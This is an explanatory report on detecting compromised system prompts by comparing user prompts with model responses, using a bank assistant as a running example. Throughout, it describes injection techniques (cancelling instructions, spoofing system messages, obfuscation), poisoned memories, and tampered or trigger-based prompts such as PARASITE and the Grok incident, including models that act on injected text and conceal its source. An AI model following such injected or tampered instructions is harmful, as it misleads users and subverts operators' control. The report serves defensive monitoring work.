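# Detecting a compromised system prompt by comparing user prompts with model responses

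## What a system prompt does and what it means to compromise one

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator, the company or person deploying a large language model, gives the model before any user writes to it. It states the model's purpose, the tone it should take and what it should decline. Attackers can change these instructions or get the model to stop following them. When they succeed, no error message appears, because the model still produces fluent text. One way to detect this is to compare users' questions with the model's answers and look for answers that do not fit. No standard method goes by this description, but versions of the idea appear in monitoring tools, classifiers that read a prompt together with its response, checks of the response against the system prompt, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Only some of these test the comparison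 itself.

A bank might run a support assistant on its website with a system prompt that tells the model to answer questions about accounts, cards, payments and loans, and to politely decline everything else. A customer types "How do I block a lost card?", which is the user prompt. The model's response is a few sentences on where to find the card settings in the app and which number to call. A response can also be an action, such as blocking the card if the bank has connected the model to its card system. Another customer asks for a pancake recipe, and the assistant replies that it can only help with banking. These are ordinary uses, but something has gone wrong if the assistant provides the recipe or answers the question about the lost card by recommending an investment site.

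### One stream of text

The bank's developers send the system prompt and the user prompt as separate items, and it is natural to picture the model receiving them separately. In fact, software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Special marker tokens show where each message starts and which role (system, user and so on) it belongs to. OpenAI (2025) documents one such layout, the Harmony format, for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Each message consists of a start marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the text and an end marker, and the next message follows directly. The guide also gives the order in which the models should settle conflicts: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (In this format the operator's system prompt travels in the "developer" message, while the "system" message holds such things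 as the current date.)

The markers are only labels, and nothing in how the model works prevents text with a low-ranking label from shaping the output more than text with a high-ranking one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can pass a customer's input to a database through a channel whose contents the database engine will never run as a command. A language model has no such channel because it predicts each token from all the text so far, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely.

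Priority for the system prompt therefore has to come from training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write down the rule that OpenAI wants its models to learn. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the highest. Then, role by role,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

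For the bank, $C_1$ contains every response that either deals with banking or declines. Many of these responses are in Spanish, so the model should comply when a customer asks for an answer in Spanish. None of them gives a pancake recipe, so if a customer demands one, the model should respond as if the demand imposed no constraint.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages that try to break the higher-ranked instruction. A short Python program checked whether the response still satisfied that instruction, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that passed. GPT-5-Mini's average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one in eight of their attempts still worked after training.

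### How often the priority holds

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested conflicts between system and user messages that were simple enough for a program to judge. They added contradictory demands to 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. Six models satisfied a single demand 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the demands conflicted, the models followed only the system message in an average of 9.6% to 45.8% of responses, depending on the model.

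*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined whether one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fails to detect the conflict or detects it and follows the user anyway. Zeng expanded the earlier test to 120,000 prompts. In some, the system message conflicted with the user message. Others put both demands in the user message and gave one of them stronger social backing, for example from a chief executive rather than an intern, or from a large majority of professionals rather than a minority.

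The first experiment used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Zeng trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict whether the response would follow the first demand, the second or neither. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It scored above 0.89 in every setting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its accuracy had mostly levelled off by about the tenth layer of the network.

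A second experiment split the score of the response's first token into the parts contributed by each demand. In 25.61% of the system–user conflicts the two demands pushed that score in opposite directions, against 16.42% when a majority backed one side. Yet the system message's share was at least as large as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts, while the majority-backed demand held its own in 71.01%. Among the cases with opposite pushes, the system message won 10.92% and the majority 71.74%. (The paper's caption calls this last pair shares of all prompts, which cannot be right, since 10.92% cannot win outright if only 6.52% come out level or ahead.)

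So the model carries a trace of the conflict but mostly follows the user. These results come from one small model, and the second experiment looks only at the first token. The conflicts also concern length, language and keywords, which are very different from a bank's rules about its business. Other models behave differently. Of the eight in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and some gave an instruction the same weight whichever channel carried it.

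Part of the variation comes from where the text is placed. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it was presented to 14 downloadable models. When an operator's policy came first, in the system message, and conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases. gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted at all. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. This counts against the idea that the role marker gives an instruction authority.

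*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides the most useful figures for the bank. It covers 32 model configurations, many of them commercial. On average, the models followed the system prompt's rule over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time. The average was 97.1% for rules that confine the model to permitted topics, as the bank's does. These tests differ too much from Geng and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but newer models do seem to follow the system prompt much more reliably. On a shared set of scenarios, reinforcing the rule in the system prompt, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%. However, McCauley and colleagues generated their user messages from templates, and an attacker who keeps rewording a message until it works is a harder test.

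When the priority fails, the response seldom contains any mention of it. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that had followed one of two competing instructions. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the rate of open acknowledgement ranged from 0.1% to 20.3%, depending on the model. An operator who wants to detect the failure therefore has to look for other signs.

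### What operators write

The bank's rule appears to be typical. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 public websites. These plugins let a website owner add an assistant without building one. The researchers recovered 219 system prompts from 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. Of these prompts, 97% told the chatbot to reject questions outside its intended scope.

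The 97% figure covers rules of very different strength. Some prompts merely tell the chatbot to admit uncertainty when the supplied material does not contain the answer. In 36% of cases, the researchers saw a template they class as insecure, which casts the chatbot as an upbeat sales agent and puts no strict limit on unrelated tasks. Another 33% followed a hardened template that explicitly forbids tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role. Because 76% of the prompts were minor variations on default templates, the figure reflects what template writers thought of at least as much as what site owners wanted. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a test set adapted from 14 real prompts in two public collections of custom chatbots, with stay-on-task rules added to all of them.

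A narrow scope makes a compromise easier to detect. The bank can specify its assistant's topics in advance, so a response about anything else stands out. A general-purpose assistant covers many more topics, so its responses give an observer much less evidence of a compromise.

### Injection, override and tampering

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, after Riley Goodside had shown that a model asked to translate a sentence would follow an instruction contained in it. Willison (2025) credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022.

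In direct injection, the user writes the attack in the user prompt. A customer of the bank might send a message claiming that the old rules have lapsed and that the assistant now writes computer programs. In indirect injection, the attack is in material that the model reads while answering, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user may be innocent. The customer with the lost card could get the investment advertisement because the assistant had read a page where a stranger had left instructions. Such exposure is common. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins could pull in a site's text without separating the owner's words from those of outsiders. On 13 of 100 online shops they checked, the chatbot was already using customer reviews. In jailbreaking, a related attack, the user tries to get past the safeguards of the company that made the model, whether or not an operator has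 given it instructions.

Both kinds of injection typically cause override, in which the bank's system prompt is unchanged but the model stops following it. Tampering means altering the text of the system prompt without authorisation. For instance, an intruder might get into the bank's settings and add a line promoting the investment site. Compromise means either override or tampering.

The bank can detect tampering by comparing the live system prompt with an approved copy, without reading any conversations. That comparison won't reveal an override, which has to be detected from the model's behavior. Checking responses against the altered prompt can miss tampering, because the model may be following that prompt faithfully.

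Forged system messages are a borderline case. Eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without verifying it, and seven of those let a visitor insert a forged system message. The operator's text remained unedited in the model's input beside the forgery, so this counts as override, although the model received system-level instructions that the operator never wrote.

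### Answers that do not fit their questions

Everything in the model's input can shape a response, but in ordinary use the user's question and the operator's rules are enough to explain it. A customer who asks the bank's assistant about a lost card gets an answer about blocking cards, and one who asks for a pancake recipe gets a refusal. If a question about a lost card brings back investment advice, neither the question nor the bank's rules explain the answer, and it is reasonable to suspect that the model is following instructions from a third source. A mismatch can also come from a mistake or a refusal, since a refusal seldom resembles the question it turns down. An attack can also produce an answer that fits the question. If a user injects a demand for a recipe and receives one, the answer breaks only the bank's rule.

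To turn the idea into a measurement, an observer picks features, which are measurable properties of a text, such as its topic, language or length, or of the model's activity while it processes the text. One common choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The prompt-response gap is the distance between the features of a user prompt and those of its response. A single gap means little without a baseline, the range of gaps that the bank's assistant shows in ordinary, uncompromised use, so the bank needs records of that use. David C similarly advises operators to know what normal use looks like and to log enough to spot departures from it, possibly including the model's full input and output.

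### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each conversation a score, for example its prompt-response gap, and flags those that score above a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's staff have sorted 1,000 old conversations by hand into 50 compromised and 950 ordinary ones, and that the detector at its current threshold produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
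| Compromised | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The true-positive rate is the share of compromised conversations that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Readers can easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alarms that are false, which is 19 out of 59, or nearly a third. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The detector might then flag 47 compromised conversations and 95 harmless ones, for a true-positive rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and about two in three alarms would be false.

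Because both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a single number that does not depend on it, the AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless conversations score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability described above.

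AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no bank would use, including those that flag half of all customers. For a busy service, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is usually a better guide than AUROC, because two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely at that threshold.

All these measures also depend on which attacks the test included. In 2022, Willison argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* against running a classifier over a model's output to look for signs of subversion, because attackers will search for the 1% of cases that a 99% effective defence misses. A monitor that prompts a human to take a look need not meet so strict a standard. But its true-positive rate is measured on a fixed collection of attacks, so it may not hold against a real attacker, who can try something outside that collection.

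## How attacks displace the system prompt and what they change in the response

An assistant that recommends an investment site to the customer with the lost card breaks the bank's rules and ignores the customer's request. Many attacks cause only one of these failures, and comparing user prompts with responses may not detect an attack that only makes the model break a rule.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, state the difference formally. They write the model's input as

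$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle,$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is the other material the model reads, such as web pages, e-mails, tool results and stored memories. An injection places the attacker's text in $u$ (direct injection) or in $d$ (indirect injection). It works by producing a response that violates the rules in $s$ or the original intent of $u$. Their definition leaves out tampering, in which the attacker edits $s$ itself, but the notation covers it well enough. Where the attacker's text sits does much to determine which of the two violations follows.

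### Six ways to build an injection

PIAtlas, the classification that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by the channel it arrives through or the attacker's goal. To derive the classes, they held the attacker's request fixed (for example, that an e-mail assistant should send meeting notes to an outside address) and asked what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They identified six parts of the text, each of which defines a class.

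They also collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them. Its labels agreed closely with one researcher's on a sample of 300. The shares below come from 4,663 templates in thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 in LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack a simulated e-mail assistant in which people could adapt to its defences.

| Class | What the attacker works on | Benchmarks | Contest |
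|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or adding a step to the task | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating the format of system messages or tool results | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as claimed authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a fictional world or an assigned persona | 14% | 4% |
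| Output coercion | The form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, through encoding, translation or rewording | 5% | 69% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because attacks combine classes; the median benchmark template uses two. Instruction manipulation is nearly universal partly because a plain command counts as an instance of it. The contest column describes what people tried against a live defence, whether or not it worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their aim.

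The contestants relied on faking a message's source and disguising its wording far more than the benchmarks did. These tactics make attacks harder to catch with a filter that checks incoming text. They matter less when comparing the user prompt with the response, because the response depends mainly on what the attacker requests. An attacker could use any of the six constructions to demand a pancake recipe, and each successful attempt would produce one. Output coercion is a partial exception, since a forced opening or format can make the response look odd beside an ordinary question.

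### Direct injection

In direct injection the attacker is the user, so a successful attack produces a response that does what the user prompt asked. Damianakis and Psounis give three examples of this that break only the application's rules: extracting a confidential system prompt, making a support bot recommend a competitor, and getting a translation tool to write code.

The prompt-response gap is small if the customer who claims that the bank's old rules have lapsed asks for a sorting program and gets one. A refusal would share less with the request, so a detector that used only the gap could rate the proper refusal as more suspicious than the compromised response.

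A customer can make the prompt and response somewhat less similar by surrounding a one-line request with 300 words of invented scenario. The response will resemble the request, while an embedding of the whole message will mostly reflect the scenario. Encoded text has a similar effect when the model decodes it and replies in plain English. But in these cases the user prompt already looks strange by itself, so an observer could flag it without waiting for the response.

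An attacker can also spread the attack over several messages, so that the last one is harmless or nearly empty. The gap between that message and its response then depends on how much of the earlier conversation the observer includes in the comparison.

### Indirect injection

In indirect injection the user is honest, so the user's prompt is a fair guide to what the response should be about. The rationale for comparing prompt and response is clearest for this route of attack.

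Companies as well as criminals can inject text. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) described prompts that Alibaba Cloud had sent to AI agents, as part of its anti-abuse measures, to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said it would stop sending them. Few users would give an agent a task that requires handing over such material, so if an agent complied, its user's request would not explain the action.

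How much the response departs from the user's request depends on whether the attacker replaces the task or adds to it. In one template that Damianakis and Psounis analyse from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, the attacker tells the model to carry out an extra step before doing what the user asked. A model that obeys can still give a good answer to the user's question. The extra step appears in its tool calls, the actions it takes in other software. An observer who compares only the user prompt with the final text would see little mismatch and miss the attack.

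Attackers can also ask the model not to mention the text that carries their instructions. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an e-mail extract data without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker addressed the instructions to the human recipient, phrased them as routine steps and asked that nobody mention the e-mail. If the model complies with that last request, its response lacks the most obvious clue to where the instructions came from.

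An observer who compares user prompts with responses does not need to find the injected text. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None combined more than three of their classes, and many depended on how the text reached the model, for instance in a comment that a web page does not display. A person looking at the page would see nothing wrong, but the model's answer might still fit the user's question badly.

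### Poisoned memory and closeness to the user's topic

Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. Once an attacker has planted a false note there, the attack no longer needs the web page or document that delivered it. The note is part of $d$ in the notation above, so this is delayed indirect injection. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested this attack in May 2026 on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

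The attack has to get through three stages: the assistant stores the false memory, a later conversation brings it up, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues write the later response as

$$y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')),$$

where $U'$ is the user's new message, $\mathcal{M}'$ is the store including the false memory, $R$ selects relevant memories and $G$ is the model writing its response. The new message appears twice in this formula. It is what the model answers, and it also determines which memories the model sees. A false memory about investments may therefore stay in the store when the customer asks about a lost card and come up when the customer asks about savings.

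To measure this, the researchers tested 400 of the attacker's goals. Half were meant to change what the assistant said in conversation, such as a false preference for a brand, and half were meant to change what an agent did with its tools. Each later session was new and no longer contained the original malicious document. Half of the requests in these sessions were close in topic to the hidden goal, and half were unrelated. A language model judged whether the response or action reflected the goal. The ranges below cover the six models.

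| | Request close to the hidden goal | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: system retrieved the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: memory shaped the answer once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Agent task: system retrieved the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: memory shaped the action once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |

For DeepSeek V4-Pro in conversation, multiplying the rates for the two filters gives roughly 81% for related requests (0.95 × 0.85) and 0.3% for unrelated ones (0.05 × 0.06), assuming the false memory is already stored. With the storing stage included, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall success of 41.0% to 73.9% in related conversations and at most 1.0% in unrelated ones. For agent tasks, success was 3.0% to 66.0% when the task was related and at most 5.0% when it was not. Storage rates varied greatly between models. When the model managed its own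 memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories aimed at agents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

These results are a problem for detectors that compare prompts with responses, because the attack rarely operates where it would be conspicuous. Pulipaka and colleagues call the main mechanism contextual assimilation. The false memory looks like useful background, such as a preference or a task requirement, and the model works it into an answer that still appears to serve the user. For example, a customer who asks where to put their savings gets savings advice that recommends the attacker's investment site.

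A rough calculation shows why closeness shrinks the gap. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the response comes from the attacker. Let $a$ be the similarity between the user prompt and an honest answer, and let $b$ be the similarity between the user prompt and the attacker's material. If the similarity of the whole response is about the weighted average of its parts, the attack lowers it by

$$a - \big[(1-\lambda)a + \lambda b\big] = \lambda(a-b).$$

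With invented values of $\lambda = 0.3$ and $a = 0.8$, investment advice inserted into an answer about a lost card might have $b = 0.1$, which lowers the similarity by 0.21. The same advice in an answer about savings might have $b = 0.7$, which lowers it by only 0.03. If the similarity for honest answers already varies by 0.1 from one customer to the next, only the larger drop stands out. Real embeddings do not average this neatly, but the formula shows that an attacker can make the drop smaller by inserting less material or keeping it on topic.

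Many memory systems also choose what to retrieve by its similarity to the user's message. Pulipaka and colleagues describe how an attacker can reword a false memory to more closely resemble the questions users are likely to ask. This makes the memory more likely to be retrieved, and probably also makes the resulting answer harder to tell from an honest one.

### Tampering that reaches every user

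The model reads a tampered system prompt in every conversation. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, May 2025) studies the consequences. An attacker might alter the prompt through a flaw in the application, a compromised software library or an intercepted connection, or might distribute an application that already contains the altered prompt.

They define the attack by its effect. Let $s^t$ be the original system prompt, $s^p$ the poisoned one and $f_M(s, x)$ the response of model $M$ to user prompt $x$. Poisoning has occurred if there is a non-empty set $X$ of user prompts such that

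$$f_M(s^p, x) \neq f_M(s^t, x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

A larger $X$ means the attack affects responses to more of what users ask. The definition is loose because it would also count an edit that improved every answer, and most models vary their wording between runs. The definition also compares two responses to the same user prompt, but an operator who sees only the live system has just one.

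Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were rating the emotion of a sentence, spotting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, judging logical statements and comparing decimal numbers. They altered the system prompt in three main ways and graded each attack as highly, partly or not effective rather than reporting success rates.

Plain instructions to skew the result were highly effective in every task and on every model. They also depended least on what the user wrote, so they affected the most user prompts. Wrong worked examples in the system prompt mostly affected user prompts that resembled them, although the effect spread further when the model could see earlier turns of the conversation. Examples with faulty reasoning worked best on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, less well on the large reasoning models and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. In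 a follow-up with DeepSeek-V3, the effect persisted even when the user prompt asked the model to reason step by step. On the number comparisons, only a user prompt that spelled out the correct steps in detail removed it.

All of these attacks degrade an answer without changing its subject. For example, the model may return an emotion score that is too low or a code review that wrongly finds no vulnerabilities. An attack can therefore reach every user while barely changing the prompt-response gap. Guo and Cai also describe tampering that inserts unrelated material, such as a phishing link in reply to a request for a dentist, but they did not test it.

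In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding unrelated material to its public replies on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed an anti-apartheid song and the claim that South Africa is carrying out a "white genocide." 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a similar exchange, in which a baseball podcast asked about another player's statistics. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

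xAI's own statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced, gave the cause as an unauthorised modification of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of company policy. Newsday (2025) attributed it to an xAI employee. The company said that whoever made the change had got around its normal review of prompt edits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. VentureBeat found the statement far from precise about the culprit and the technical details. It does not explain, for instance, why an instruction about one political topic surfaced in answers about baseball.

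The Grok case is about as easy for a gap detector as tampering can be. The questions had clear subjects, but the answers kept turning to the same unrelated subject for different people. Ordinary users could see that something was wrong without access to the system prompt.

An earlier change to Grok would have been much harder to detect this way. In February 2025, the chatbot briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit to the prompt. An answer that leaves out some sources still addresses the question, so it might look normal.

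After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Engadget reports that the company was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for problems with Grok's answers that its automated systems had missed. Publishing the prompts gives outsiders a reference copy, while the monitoring team would have to work from Grok's answers.

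### Tampering that waits for chosen questions

To avoid notice, an attacker can make the altered instruction apply only in certain cases. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a mild example that came to light in November 2026. The security company Check Point found that Haiou, a free bundle people install to jailbreak OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also edits the global instructions that Codex follows in every session. After the edit, a common greeting brings up an advertisement for a paid service that relays requests to language models. Check Point calls this "prompt adware".

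The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) lists "hi" and "are you there?" among the triggers. By then, 403 GitHub users had starred the project since its release in July and 77 had copied it. Check Point did not see Haiou steal company data and has no evidence that the advertised service is malicious. The developer had also experimented with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which in Check Point's tests recognised the injection and declined to follow it.

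Greetings are an unusual case for a gap detector because they have almost no subject, so the distance between a greeting and its reply is weak evidence by itself. But normal replies to greetings are very similar, so an advertisement would stand out against a baseline built only from greetings. It might not stand out against a baseline that also included long coding requests. Drimel warns that the same method could bias technical advice or steer recommendations. When a user asks for a recommendation, a biased one would resemble the poisoned-memory cases, where the attacker's material is already on topic.

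*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, May 2025) tests a stricter version, in which the system prompt makes the model answer chosen questions wrongly without affecting its other answers. In the paper's scenario, the attacker uploads the prompt to a public marketplace and an unsuspecting user adopts it. Comparing the live system prompt with the approved copy can't detect this attack because the approved copy was already poisoned.

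For their main test, Pham and Le picked trivia questions that the model could answer correctly. They tuned each poisoned prompt on a few examples, then tested it on 100 new phrasings of the targeted question and 1,000 unrelated questions. The score, from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

With a hand-written system prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.28 on the targeted questions and 68.22 on the others. With the poisoned prompt, its score on the targeted questions fell to 52.44, while its score on the others rose to 71.44. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 99.55 to 69.47 on the targeted questions and from 69.15 to 61.00 on the others. These two tests used only ten target questions per model. On three of the four downloadable models, the score on the targeted questions fell from above 95 to between 28 and 35. The fourth, Llama2-7B, fell from 54 to 33.

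Pham and Le describe the damage to ordinary answers as minimal, which fits GPT-4o-mini better than the downloadable models, which scored 6 to 18 points lower on unrelated questions than they did with the hand-written prompt. A loss that large might show up in a large sample of an application's answers, but probably as lower accuracy rather than a wider gap.

The attack was less effective when it had to produce one particular false answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score for giving the attacker's answer rose from 41.52 to 73.03 when the question offered two options, but only from 58.55 to 62.18 when the model had to answer in its own words.

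The wrong answers look ordinary. In one example, the poisoned prompt led DeepSeek-7B to describe the Austrian physicist Christian Doppler as German. The reply names a nationality, as the question required, and the embedding of "German physicist" would probably be about as close to that of the question as the embedding of "Austrian physicist". Only someone who knows the answer or can check it would notice the error.

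Inspecting the system prompt did not help much either. Pham and Le tested four safeguards on the poisoned prompts, including GPT-5 as a judge and Azure's content filter, and each detected fewer than 7% of them. By comparison, GPT-5 caught about 81% of prompts from an older attack that leaves visible gibberish. Correcting the poisoned prompts' spelling and grammar with GPT-4o-mini only slightly reduced their effect on two-option questions. On DeepSeek-7B, the score for the attacker's answer fell from 58.9 to 55.8.

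### Routes and traces

None of these studies measured the gap between user prompts and responses. The gaps below are inferences from the kinds of response each attack produced, and assume the observer compares the user prompt with the response text. A "departure" means a departure from the operator's intended system prompt, even where an attacker has changed the live one.

| Route | Where the attacker's text sits | Expected prompt-response gap | Expected departure from the intended system prompt |
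|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | User prompt | Small, though a long cover story or encoded text can widen it | Large |
| Indirect injection that replaces the user's task | Web page, e-mail or tool result | Large | Large if the operator limits the assistant's topics |
| Indirect injection that adds a step | Web page, e-mail or tool result | Small in the final text; the trace is in the model's actions | Depends on whether the rules cover the added action |
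| Poisoned memory | Stored notes about the user | Small, because the memory mostly acts on related requests | Often slight, since the answer stays on a permitted topic |
| Tampering that inserts a foreign subject | System prompt | Large, and potentially for every user | Large |
| Tampering that skews answers | System prompt | Small, even if every user is affected | Wrong or biased answers on permitted topics |
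| Conditional tampering | System prompt | Small if the false answer stays on topic, larger if the trigger brings up unrelated material; near the baseline for other questions | Mostly confined to the chosen questions |

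## Measuring the gap between a prompt and its response

A program can check a real conversation for a suspicious gap by measuring the same features in the user prompt and the response, calculating the distance between them, and flagging the conversation if the distance is unusual for the application. The program needs only the two texts and a record of past conversations, so the bank could run this check on its chat logs even if it rents the model from another company.

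### Choosing the features

LangKit, an open-source toolkit from WhyLabs, is a good guide to what is easy to measure. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* describes measurements for most of the features in the table below. This report adds language as a feature, and all the comparisons in the last column except the one for embeddings.

| Feature | Typical measurement | How to compare prompt and response |
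|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A list of numbers from a small language model | Cosine similarity |
| Topic | A label, or the share of the text on each topic | Same or different label, or Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Sentiment | A score from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) | Subtract |
| Toxicity | A classifier's score from 0 to 1 | Subtract |
| Reading level | A formula based on the length of words and sentences | Subtract |
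| Language | A label from a language identifier | Same or different |
| Length | A count of words or characters | Divide one by the other |

LangKit calculates sentiment, toxicity and reading level for one text at a time, so an operator has to subtract one score from the other to get the gap between a prompt and its response. Many of these gaps are large in ordinary use, because customers tend to write short and sometimes angry messages, while the bank's assistant sends longer, more polite replies. A gap in sentiment is worth investigating only if it differs from the usual gap, for example when a polite question gets an abusive reply.

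Features also need to be specific enough for the application. LangKit's default topics are law, finance, medical, education, politics and support. If a bank's customer asks about savings and the response promotes the attacker's investment site, LangKit would probably label both texts "finance". The bank would do better to define its own topics, such as cards, loans and investments, which LangKit allows.

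Different features can even give opposite results. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) measured how far human facilitators and the model Llama 3.1 8B each departed from the preceding conversation. The humans departed further when distance was measured with the same embedding model that LangKit uses (an effect size of 0.64, where 0 means no difference). A measure based on shared words, with extra weight for rare ones, showed almost no difference (0.002). Llama departed further when topic distributions were compared (0.70), and this held for all five topic counts tested. The study was not about attacks, but it suggests that "distance from the conversation" is not a single quantity that any reasonable feature will capture.

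### Calculating a distance

For embeddings, the usual measure is cosine similarity. If the user prompt has the embedding $u$ and the response has the embedding $v$, each a list of $n$ numbers, then

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$, drawn as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The corresponding distance is $1-\cos(u,v)$.

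Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns cards and one for how much it concerns investments. A question about a lost card might be (3, 1), a normal answer (4, 2) and a hijacked answer (1, 3). The question's similarity to the normal answer is 14/√200, or 0.99, and its similarity to the hijacked answer is 6/10, or 0.60. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a plain meaning.

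Topics call for another measure when a text covers several of them. Let $P$ be the share of the prompt on each topic and $A$ the share of the response on each topic. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+A)$:

$$D_{JS}(P\|A) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(A\|M), \qquad D_{KL}(P\|M) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i}.$$

The inner quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of extra bits needed to encode topics drawn from $P$ with a code designed for $M$. The KL divergence of $A$ from $P$ is infinite whenever the response contains a topic that the prompt lacks, which is the case of interest here. Comparing $A$ and $P$ each with their average, $M$, avoids this, and the result always lies between 0 (the same mix of topics) and 1 (no topic in common).

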